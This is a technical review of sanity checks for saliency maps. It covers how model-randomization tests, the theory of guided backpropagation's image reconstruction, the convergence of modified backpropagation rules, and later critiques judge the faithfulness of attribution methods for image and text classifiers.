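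Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of these are rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels. One ignores the signs of the scores and the other keeps them. Suppose four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before the reset and −4, 3, 2 and −1 after it. Without signs, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. With signs, the first pixel drops from the top to the bottom and the correlation is −0.2.

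The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a window 5 pixels wide over both maps and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. The fourth measure, the histogram of gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not derivatives of the network. SSIM and HOG suit natural images, so Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet.

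"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what unrelated maps would score. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. A high score therefore means that two maps have something in common, but that may only be the photograph they were made from, not anything about the network.

Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1, which removes differences in overall strength. This matters for Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the output. If a reset network gives a different output, the raw scores must have a different total, so the unscaled map can't be the same. They argue that a person looking at the map would not see this total anyway.

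### Results by method

| Method | Weights reset at random | Trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | Object still visible, but signed ranking collapses | Signs change, but digit still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

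Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. A reviewer said both changed drastically as soon as the top layer was reset. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that SSIM treats areas where both maps are blank as a perfect match, and Grad-CAM maps are often blank over much of the image.

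For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, Adebayo and colleagues reported "no change regardless of model degradation" in any of the networks or image collections. Resetting any single layer also left the maps almost the same. In a medical example, they used a related network, Inception v4, which estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one made with completely random weights.

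This result undermines both of the older standards. If a map stays the same after the reset, it is just as crisp and its peak is still inside the same box. Guided backpropagation could therefore score a hit on a bird for a network that no longer recognises birds.

The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were reset, and their unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores reflected this resemblance to the original maps. However, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were reset.

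The signed correlation does not separate these two methods from the plain gradient, since the curves for all three coincide on Inception v3. The gradient map also looks different after the reset, however, while the other two still show the bird. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on how it is used. A program comparing signed scores would detect the reset, but a person looking at a heatmap of absolute values could easily miss it.

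In the shuffled-label test, SmoothGrad and gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still had positive scores across most of the digit. The digit also remained clear in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these for the maps of a properly trained network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same problem with AlexNet. After the network was trained on digits with shuffled labels, its gradient times input map for a 3 still showed a 3. A modified version of the method removed the 3.

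### A bug, and what later runs found

The Guided Grad-CAM result should have looked suspicious because the method multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The product should change when the Grad-CAM map changes, and it should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version seemed to match the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel. In one figure, the top left corner was blank in the Grad-CAM map but not in the Guided Grad-CAM map.

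*When Explanations Lie* (2019) later confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the maps of both methods unchanged for the early layers. Its guided backpropagation maps differ from those published in 2018. The claim of "no change" is therefore too strong for guided backpropagation, and the evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is doubtful because its maps may not have been correct.

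A separate experiment supported the main finding about guided backpropagation. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) repeated the cascading test on a chest X-ray classifier and measured how well each method's maps correlated with the originals. Guided backpropagation still produced a very similar map after a significant part of the network was reset. "Very similar" is weaker than "identical", but it is enough to make the method a poor choice for debugging.

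A shorter forerunner of the paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), was less favourable to gradient maps. It made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both to the eye and by rank correlation. The researchers averaged the correlations over 200 images from each collection. For gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation declined at first but then held up remarkably well, especially while they were resetting the middle blocks of Inception v3. The full paper, which also responds to criticism of the forerunner, counts the gradient among the methods that pass.

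*Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the test on different networks, and its results support the later view. It reset every layer and used unsigned rank correlation to compare maps from before and after the reset on 565 ImageNet photographs. On the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, gradient and Grad-CAM maps had the correlations closest to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation kept more of its ranking, and one version had the highest correlation on VGG-16, at 0.341. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients and Layer-CAM had the highest correlations, followed closely by two versions of relevance propagation at 0.254 and 0.250.

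These correlations are modest, so even the most stable rankings change a lot when every layer is random. The results also depend on the measure. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of the image, had low rank correlations on VGG-16 but HOG scores of about 0.86. The patches depend only on the photograph, so their borders stay in place after the reset and HOG counts them as matching edges.

### Why the outline survives

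Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. Resetting the model's weights changes only the gradient, so the photograph's pixel values still enter the calculation unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues measured how much of a photograph remains visible when it is multiplied by random noise instead of a gradient. They took an ImageNet photograph $x$ and drew two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, to stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. They then compared the products $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The photograph dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically.

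A short calculation shows why the signs make such a difference. Suppose $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent and have mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i u_i)(x_i v_i)\big] = x_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[u_i]\,\mathbb{E}[v_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|x_i u_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|u_i|$$

The first equation means that a pixel's signed scores in the two maps are unrelated. The second means that doubling a pixel's value doubles the average size of its score in both maps. A heatmap of absolute values will therefore look like a speckled copy of the photograph whichever random vector is used. This matches the results for Integrated Gradients, where the bird remained visible even though the signed ranking was largely lost.

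The effect is strongest for digits, because their background has the value zero and the product there is zero whatever the gradient. A reviewer doubted that the effect would be as strong for photographs, which have few zero-valued regions, and thought the real fault of these methods was that they treat zero specially. The published experiment did use photographs. But the gradients of a reset network are not independent noise, because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters. The experiment shows that multiplying by the input is enough to produce the effect, but it does not rule out other contributions. Adebayo and colleagues were also cautious, writing that such methods "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look noisy.

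### The linear case

In a linear model, one can work out the maps by hand. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image. SmoothGrad also gives $w$, because averaging a constant changes nothing. For Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

The published paper has $w/2$ here instead of $w$ because of a stray $\alpha$ inside the integral. The slope of a linear function is the same all along the path, so the $\alpha$ doesn't belong there. Completeness also requires the scores to add up to $w \cdot (x - x')$, and the printed version gives only half of that. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged.

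Take an image of three pixels and a baseline of zero, and replace the trained weights with random ones:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, trained weights | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, random weights | −7.5 | 0 | 1 |

When signs are ignored, the gradient ranks the pixels 3, 1, 2 the first time and in reverse order, 2, 1, 3, the second. Integrated Gradients ranks them 1, 3, 2 both times because pixel 1 is much brighter than the others and pixel 2 is black. When signs are included, pixel 1 falls from first to last in the Integrated Gradients ranking.

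For a full-sized image, the gradient map of a random linear model is white noise, and the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy version of the image. The linear case doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, because the model has no ReLUs or convolutional layers. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, and compared the failing methods' maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

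### No verdict on existing methods

The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes some methods as independent of the model. This claim is broader than the evidence, because the tests replace the weights but keep the architecture. A reviewer asked for "model parameters" in place of some of the bolder wording.

The difference matters because a network with random weights can still extract useful features from images. The earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment on MNIST that used features from an untrained convolutional network to classify digits. Features taken just after the first layer worked best, with an error of 2 percent. A map that is insensitive to the weights could therefore still reflect how the architecture processes images. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map might be useful, but only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.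 Finding out what a particular classifier learned about wolves or cows also requires information about its weights.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes its work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and suggests investigating other invariances. It does not claim that passing the tests makes the gradient and Grad-CAM faithful. The slides for a later talk list three open questions: how to choose among the methods that pass, whether developers can debug a model with them, and what to make of other classes of explanation, such as those based on concepts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied debugging by introducing known faults, such as misleading cues in the training data, and assessing whether explanations helped to find them.

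## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the image?

Guided backpropagation maps barely change when a network's upper layers are reset or when a different class is chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi had noticed the insensitivity to class by 2016. It also fits the Grad-CAM user study, in which online workers could not tell which of two objects a guided backpropagation map represented. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, confirmed the observation and explained it by showing that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the input image, which is why its map of a cat photograph looks like a cat.

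### The same map for every class

Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the class with the highest logit and for two classes picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. They then measured the distance between the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, both in the trained network and in one with random weights.

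A large distance between the maps for two classes doesn't by itself show that a method is good. A random network's gradient maps also differed widely between classes, as any two pictures of noise would, even though its classes mean nothing. A small distance is more informative, because a map that looks the same for "tabby" and for an unrelated class can't show what in the image favoured "tabby".

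In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. That is what one would expect if those two methods reproduce the image, since the image had hardly changed either.

The linear approximation that justifies gradient maps can't explain these results. A linear model has no ReLUs, and without ReLUs the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are the same method. Any explanation of why they differ needs a model with at least one layer of ReLUs.

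### One patch and a thousand filters

Nie and colleagues therefore analysed a very small network with one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They call it a three-layer network because they count the input. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so it has learned nothing about the objects in images.

Let $y$ be one patch of the image, written as a list of pixel values, and let $w_i$ be the $i$th filter. The filter's unit at this patch is active if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, which means that the filter agrees with the patch more than it disagrees. Let $v_i$ be the weight from that unit to the logit of the class in question. On the backward pass, $v_i$ is the signal that arrives at the unit. The patch's contribution to each map is then

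$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0,\; v_i > 0} v_i\, w_i$$

The guided sum contains only filters that correlate positively with the patch, and it gives them only positive weights. Every term therefore points at least partly in the direction of the patch. The choice of class affects only which filters drop out and how large the remaining weights are.

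For example, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) both respond with a value of 1 to a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0).

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two filters | 1 and −3 | −2 and 1 |
| Gradient | (−2, 4) | (−1, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The two gradients are quite different, and both have a negative first component although the patch's is positive. The guided results have the same first component, which lies along the patch, and differ only in the second, where the patch is zero. With many filters, the parts along the patch add up and the parts perpendicular to it mostly cancel.

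Suppose there are 1,000 filters and every weight comes from a standard normal distribution. Split each filter into a component $a_i$ along the patch and components in the directions at right angles to it. The unit is active exactly when $a_i > 0$. The average of a standard normal draw with its negative values set to zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and this applies both to $a_i$ and to $v_i$. The two are independent, so the expected sum along the patch is

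$$1000 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1000}{2\pi} \approx 159$$

In any other direction, positive and negative values are equally likely and the expected sum is zero. About a quarter of the filters survive both conditions, so the typical size of the noise there is $\sqrt{1000/4} \approx 16$. The same calculation for the other two methods gives no signal at all:

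| | Sum along the patch | Sum in each other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 159 ± 15 | 0 ± 16 |
| Gradient | 0 ± 22 | 0 ± 22 |
| DeconvNet, without pooling | 0 ± 22 | 0 ± 22 |

The gradient has no preferred direction because half of its weights $v_i$ are negative and cancel the other half. DeconvNet keeps only positive weights but ignores whether a unit was active, so it adds up filters that agree with the patch and filters that oppose it. Recovering the patch requires keeping only positive weights and only active units, and guided backpropagation does both. Choosing another class replaces the $v_i$ with new random numbers, but the sum along the patch is again near 159.

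The published proof has $2/\pi$ where this calculation has $1/(2\pi)$, because it averages over only the positive draws and leaves out the zeros. This makes its signal four times too large, but the error doesn't affect the theorem because the maps are rescaled for display.

### From patches back to the photograph

The sum recovers a patch's pattern of light and dark (its direction) but not the pattern's overall strength (its length). For example, patches with values (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come back as (0.6, 0.8) times the same constant.

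To get from patches to an image, the backward pass puts each recovered patch back in its place and adds up the overlaps. If $x_m$ is a pixel's value in the photograph, the pixel's total is proportional to

$$x_m \sum_{j\,:\; \text{patch } j \text{ contains } m} \frac{1}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

Nie and colleagues ignore the borders of the image, where fewer patches overlap, and assume that all patches have the same length. The sum is then the same for every pixel, so the map is the photograph multiplied by a constant. They conclude in their recovery theorem that, with enough filters, the guided map of a random three-layer network is approximately the input image for every class.

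Patches of a real photograph differ in length, so the factor is larger where the pixel values are small. The recovered picture should therefore have more even local contrast than the original, with stronger faint details. The recovery is then inexact, but the picture would be no less recognisable and no more informative about the class.

### Small filters, pooling and depth

The noise in the example is about 16 in each direction, and the number of directions depends on the size of the filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, which leaves 26 directions other than the patch's own. Their combined noise is about $16 \times \sqrt{26}$, or 81, well below the signal of 159. In a fully connected layer, each unit's patch is the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 directions, and their combined noise of around 6,100 hides the signal.

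The number of filters needed thus grows in proportion to the filter's size. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters when each is 3 by 3 by 3. Convolutional networks have small filters for reasons unrelated to saliency maps, which is partly why guided backpropagation's maps look so good on them.

Their experiments were consistent with this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 and enlarged the hidden layer to 70,000 units. The guided backpropagation map improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

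DeconvNet also produces recognisable pictures in practice, although the calculation predicts noise. The difference comes from max pooling. At a pooling layer, DeconvNet sends its signal back to the position of the largest value in each window. That value is usually positive, so pooling usually sends the signal to units that were active, a condition DeconvNet does not impose itself. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, its DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two methods' maps kept their general appearance.

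The substitute is imperfect because DeconvNet sends the signal to exactly one unit in each window, even when none or several are active. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may cause the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

Adding layers changes this result little. In a deep random network, the signal passes back through many random weights before it reaches the first convolutional layer. Nie and colleagues show that, for wide layers, its values there behave approximately like independent normal draws with mean zero, as the $v_i$ do in the small network. They confirmed this with a random VGG-16, where guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the finest details of the photograph. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results with some added grid-like texture, which they tentatively attribute to the connections that skip layers.

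### What training changes

The theorem assumes random filters, so it does not cover trained networks, which are the ones most people make saliency maps for. Many first-layer filters in a trained network detect edges, so a patch without edges may activate none of them and disappear from the guided map. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result as partial recovery, because the trained network determines which patches of the photograph remain in the map but not what they look like.

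To explain why the surviving patches don't depend on the class, they compared two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms of the two units' incoming weights were very similar, so they concluded that the guided maps of any two units in the layer are almost the same. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a histogram records how many weights have each value but not which inputs they belong to. Shuffling a unit's weights among its inputs can change what the unit responds to without changing its histogram.

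Their experiments on partly trained networks are better evidence. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The guided map lost more of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once nearly all of them had trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. The fully connected layers turn the detected features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on them can't show why one class scored higher than another.

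Early layers matter more to a guided map than late ones. In a second series of experiments, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights into every layer but one, which they left random. When the first layer was random, the map was blurry. When a middle layer was random, the map was sharp but included much of the background. When the random layer was in the last convolutional block, the map was sharp and the background was gone.

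These comparisons used a handful of photographs, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Even so, the comparisons qualify the sanity checks' finding of "no change" in guided maps, which was partly due to a bug. Guided maps depend on the convolutional weights, which affect how sharp the maps are and how much background they keep. The maps barely depend on the layers that determine the class.

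### How much like an edge detector?

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and found some methods' maps "strikingly similar" to that output. On their three example photographs, guided backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely by structural similarity. These were also the methods that failed the sanity checks. The researchers then multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, leaving only its edges, and the result looked much like the guided maps.

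They used a small network to explain where the edges come from. It applies a single filter of 3 by 3 weights to a grey image, puts the results through ReLUs and adds them all up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the borders, the gradient of the output at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial\, l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

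The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active, not on the pixel values themselves, so it can take at most 512 different values. In a uniform region, all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes.

The effect appears in a single row of pixels that continues unchanged on both sides, with a filter whose weights are −2 for the left neighbour, 1 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for the right neighbour.

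| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit active | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gradient is zero in the flat stretches and nonzero around the step. Raising the bright pixels from 5 to 500 would leave the gradient unchanged, because the same two units would be active. With this filter, a row that steps down from 5 to 1 would activate no units, so the map would not show that edge.

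The example explains why edges appear, but not why guided backpropagation fails where the plain gradient passes. The network adds up its units, so the backward signal that reaches each of them is +1. Because there are no negative signals to discard, guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient. The two methods differ because of the mixture of positive and negative weights in later layers, which the theorem of Nie and colleagues covers and this network leaves out. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to stacked layers.

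In the published reviews of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, all three reviewers had doubts about the comparison between saliency maps and edges. One called the analysis of the convolutional layer "hand wavy" and pointed to places where the maps didn't follow edges, such as the vegetation in front of a lighthouse and much of the inside of a bird. This reviewer asked for numbers and for a comparison with standard edge filters in the small network. Another found the likeness unsurprising, since neural networks process edges and shapes, and wanted a simple correlation between the edges and the maps. The published appendix does give similarity scores, but shared blank areas raise structural similarity, and an edge map is mostly blank.

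The most serious objection came from the third reviewer, who argued that a network with one convolutional layer and pooling is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges may be a correct explanation of it. This is right about the small network, where the map is the exact gradient, so a map's resemblance to an edge detector's output doesn't prove it unfaithful. The case against guided backpropagation has to be based on its failure to respond to the class and to the upper layers, and the resemblance mainly helps people picture that failure.

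Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation on a trained network with a simple edge detector that subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel's own value. The outputs looked very similar at first glance, but the detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, while the guided maps omitted part of the background, which an edge detector cannot do.

Some evidence suggests that the edges in these maps are the wrong thing to highlight. *When Explanations Lie* cites an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape, and classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Guided backpropagation and its relatives mostly draw contours, so a reader of their maps would conclude that the network recognises animals by their outlines.

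### Rules that lose the upper layers

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that replace the gradient with their own rule. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf) tested a range of these methods, found that almost all ignore the network's later layers, and proved why for one large group.

Excitation Backprop, deep Taylor decomposition and one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all use the same rule, which passes scores down only through positive contributions. Passing scores through a layer multiplies them by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing them through many layers multiplies many such matrices together.

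In a simple example, each layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its score to the unit directly below it and one-third to the other unit in that lower layer. Two backward passes start at the top layer, one from the first unit, which stands for "cat", and one from the second, which stands for "dog".

| Layers passed | Scores starting from cat | Scores starting from dog |
|---|---|---|
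| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Each layer mixes the scores a little more, and nothing ever separates them again. After five layers the two passes are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an endless sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$, so for any starting signal $v$

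$$C v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

The result is always a multiple of $c$. The starting signal affects only the multiplier, and rescaling the map for display removes that multiplier, except perhaps for its sign.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues then measured convergence in actual networks by starting two backward passes from random signals and recording the cosine similarity between them at each layer, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99.

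They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

| Method | Converges? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with positive contributions only | Yes | Product of non-negative matrices |
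| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | An extra ReLU on the backward signal |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative scores influence each other |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | No | They use the true gradient |
| Grad-CAM, occlusion | No | They have no modified rule running back to the pixels |

The proof doesn't apply to guided backpropagation because the method's extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so no fixed sequence of matrices describes it. Sixt and colleagues found by measurement that guided backpropagation also converges, and they refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

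DeepLIFT offers a test of this explanation. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and passes positive and negative differences down separately, though negative weights let the two streams influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, as their theory predicts. Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation to remove negative scores, which preserve information about the upper layers.

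Some repairs don't remove the cause of the problem. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, one of the best methods in the pointing game, makes its maps more sensitive to the class by introducing negative values at the final layer, but the layers below still use the old rule. Sixt and colleagues expect this sensitivity to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers. They found a similar limitation in a version of LRP that uses a gradient-like rule for the fully connected layers and the positive rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, resetting the weights made regions of the map brighter or dimmer but didn't change the details within them.

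Guided backpropagation can redraw the image and still get a high pointing score. If the upper layers brighten the region around the dog, the peak will land on the dog, but the fine lines inside that region may still be the same for every class.

Sixt and colleagues also consider why so few people had noticed the problem. Without a known correct map to compare against, it is easy to blame the network for a strange map rather than the method. The standard image collections also mostly show one kind of object per picture, so there is seldom a second class whose map would look suspiciously similar. They add that the problem may be harmless in some uses, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are themselves predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

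### Do the maps show what the network takes in?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps respond weakly to changes in the weights, but interpret them more favourably, as the information in the input that the model uses. Their theory covers rules that filter out negative signals, a broader group than the rules of Sixt and colleagues, and so includes guided backpropagation and RectGrad. According to the theory, these rules keep the backward signal aligned with the input at each layer in turn.

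For guided backpropagation, a little algebra shows why some alignment is unavoidable. Let $h$ be the input to a layer and $z_i = w_i \cdot h$ the value that unit $i$ computes from it, leaving out biases. If $R_i$ is the signal arriving from above, guided backpropagation hands down

$$r = \sum_{i:\; z_i > 0,\; R_i > 0} R_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \cdot h = \sum_{i:\; z_i > 0,\; R_i > 0} R_i\, z_i \ge 0$$

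Every term in the second sum is positive. The next ReLU down may discard negative entries of $r$, but $h$ has no negative entries there, so this cannot decrease the product. The same argument applies at each layer down to the image. Unlike the recovery theorem, it does not assume random weights, and it holds for every class. It is also weaker, since a positive product guarantees only that the map and the image are less than 90 degrees apart. Under the plain gradient, $R_i$ can be negative, so the product can have either sign.

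On this view, a guided map can still depend on the network. Zheng and colleagues point out that destroying the alignment between layers will also change the final map. Nie and colleagues' results with partly trained networks support this point, since training the convolutional layers removed background from the maps. A patch that activates no filter contributes nothing to the network's output, so leaving it out of the map is accurate. Zheng and colleagues also discuss an earlier observation that many of these methods do well in tests that hide pixels, which would be odd if their maps were worthless.

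But "the information a network uses" can mean either everything that gets through the early layers or only what the final answer depended on. In the classifier that recognises cows by grass, the early filters will probably respond to the edges of the cow as well as to the blades of grass, even if the last layer gives the cow's features no weight. A guided map would then show both the cow and the grass, whether the class being explained was "cow" or "horse". The map would be a fair picture of what entered the network, but someone checking whether the classifier will work on a beach would learn nothing from it.

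The random network is even harder to reconcile with the defence. Its guided map is the most complete and reproduces the whole photograph, although the network can't recognise anything. If the map shows the information the network uses, then this network uses nearly all of it, so "using" can mean no more than letting information through.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the alignment in a trained VGG-16. For each layer, they took the most active tenth of the units and the least active tenth of the nonzero units, traced each group back to the image, and compared the results with the input. They report a notable difference between strong and weak units in the bottom layers, which supports the idea that the maps reflect what the early filters detect. But the original complaint was about the top layers, where the network combines those features to classify the image, and a difference in the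 bottom layers doesn't address it.

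## Are the randomization tests themselves sound?

Critics of the randomization tests mostly accept that a saliency map should depend on the model it explains. But they argue that a map can look similar after the model's weights are randomized even if the method doesn't ignore those weights, and that a change in the map doesn't show that it was a good explanation.

### Shared zeros and missing signs

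The shorter forerunner of the 2018 paper had reported rank correlations close to 1 between Integrated Gradients maps of digits from before and after the reset. In the first reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced these high correlations to two choices in the analysis. Both researchers had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, and they defended only that method, using only MNIST.

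One choice was to count the black pixels, which always score zero with a black baseline and make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image. Suppose a fraction $k$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation for a large map is

$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for $k = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $k = 0.8$, so the maps of two unrelated networks would seem almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the average correlation over 50 digits fell to about 0.4 as soon as they reset the output layer. It fell no further because both maps still contained the digit's brightness. Multiplying digits by random vectors gave nearly the same correlation, 0.424.

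The other choice was to ignore signs. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to 0. Sundararajan and Taly also drew maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of an 8 changed colour as they reset the layers. The trained network's scores followed whole strokes, while the reset networks' scores formed disconnected pieces.

Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to their earlier paper saying that the full paper addressed these concerns. The full paper compares maps with and without signs, and its main network classifies photographs, which have far fewer black pixels. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualization needs more work, and they don't claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy. They argue that the problem lies in how people display the signed scores of Integrated Gradients, not in the scores themselves. The point about black pixels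 doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which has no baseline and doesn't multiply by the input.

### Images, text and the input multiplier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to Integrated Gradients maps. They computed the maps on an Inception network with and without the factor $(x - x')$. The outline of the object remained in the maps with the factor, while those without it looked random from the third stage of the reset onwards and had an SSIM about half as high.

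Rank correlation, by contrast, fell to about zero after the first reset for both versions, including the one whose maps still showed the object. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points to the same conflict in the original checks, where some measures differed between maps that looked very similar.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive sentences from negative ones. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, so they scored each word by adding up the scores of its numbers, and positive and negative scores largely cancelled. The maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed at once, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

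They concluded that saliency maps for text are more sensitive to the model's weights than saliency maps for images. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they used SSIM to compare the image maps and cosine similarity to compare the text maps. They also computed rank correlation for both, and the typical value was near zero for each. Most of the difference seems to come from the visible outline in images, which SSIM picks up and a row of words doesn't have. The experiments were also small, with ten random resets of each layer for a single example and a check on ten examples.

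They advise computing a map with and without the multiplier to see what disappears. This won't help with guided backpropagation, which they note fails for a different reason.

### Is the task to blame?

In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network should use it, and an untrained one may respond to it too. The correct maps for the two networks could be nearly the same, so a perfect method would seem to fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make this argument for MNIST and suggest that ImageNet has a milder version of the problem because its photographs tend to show one central object.

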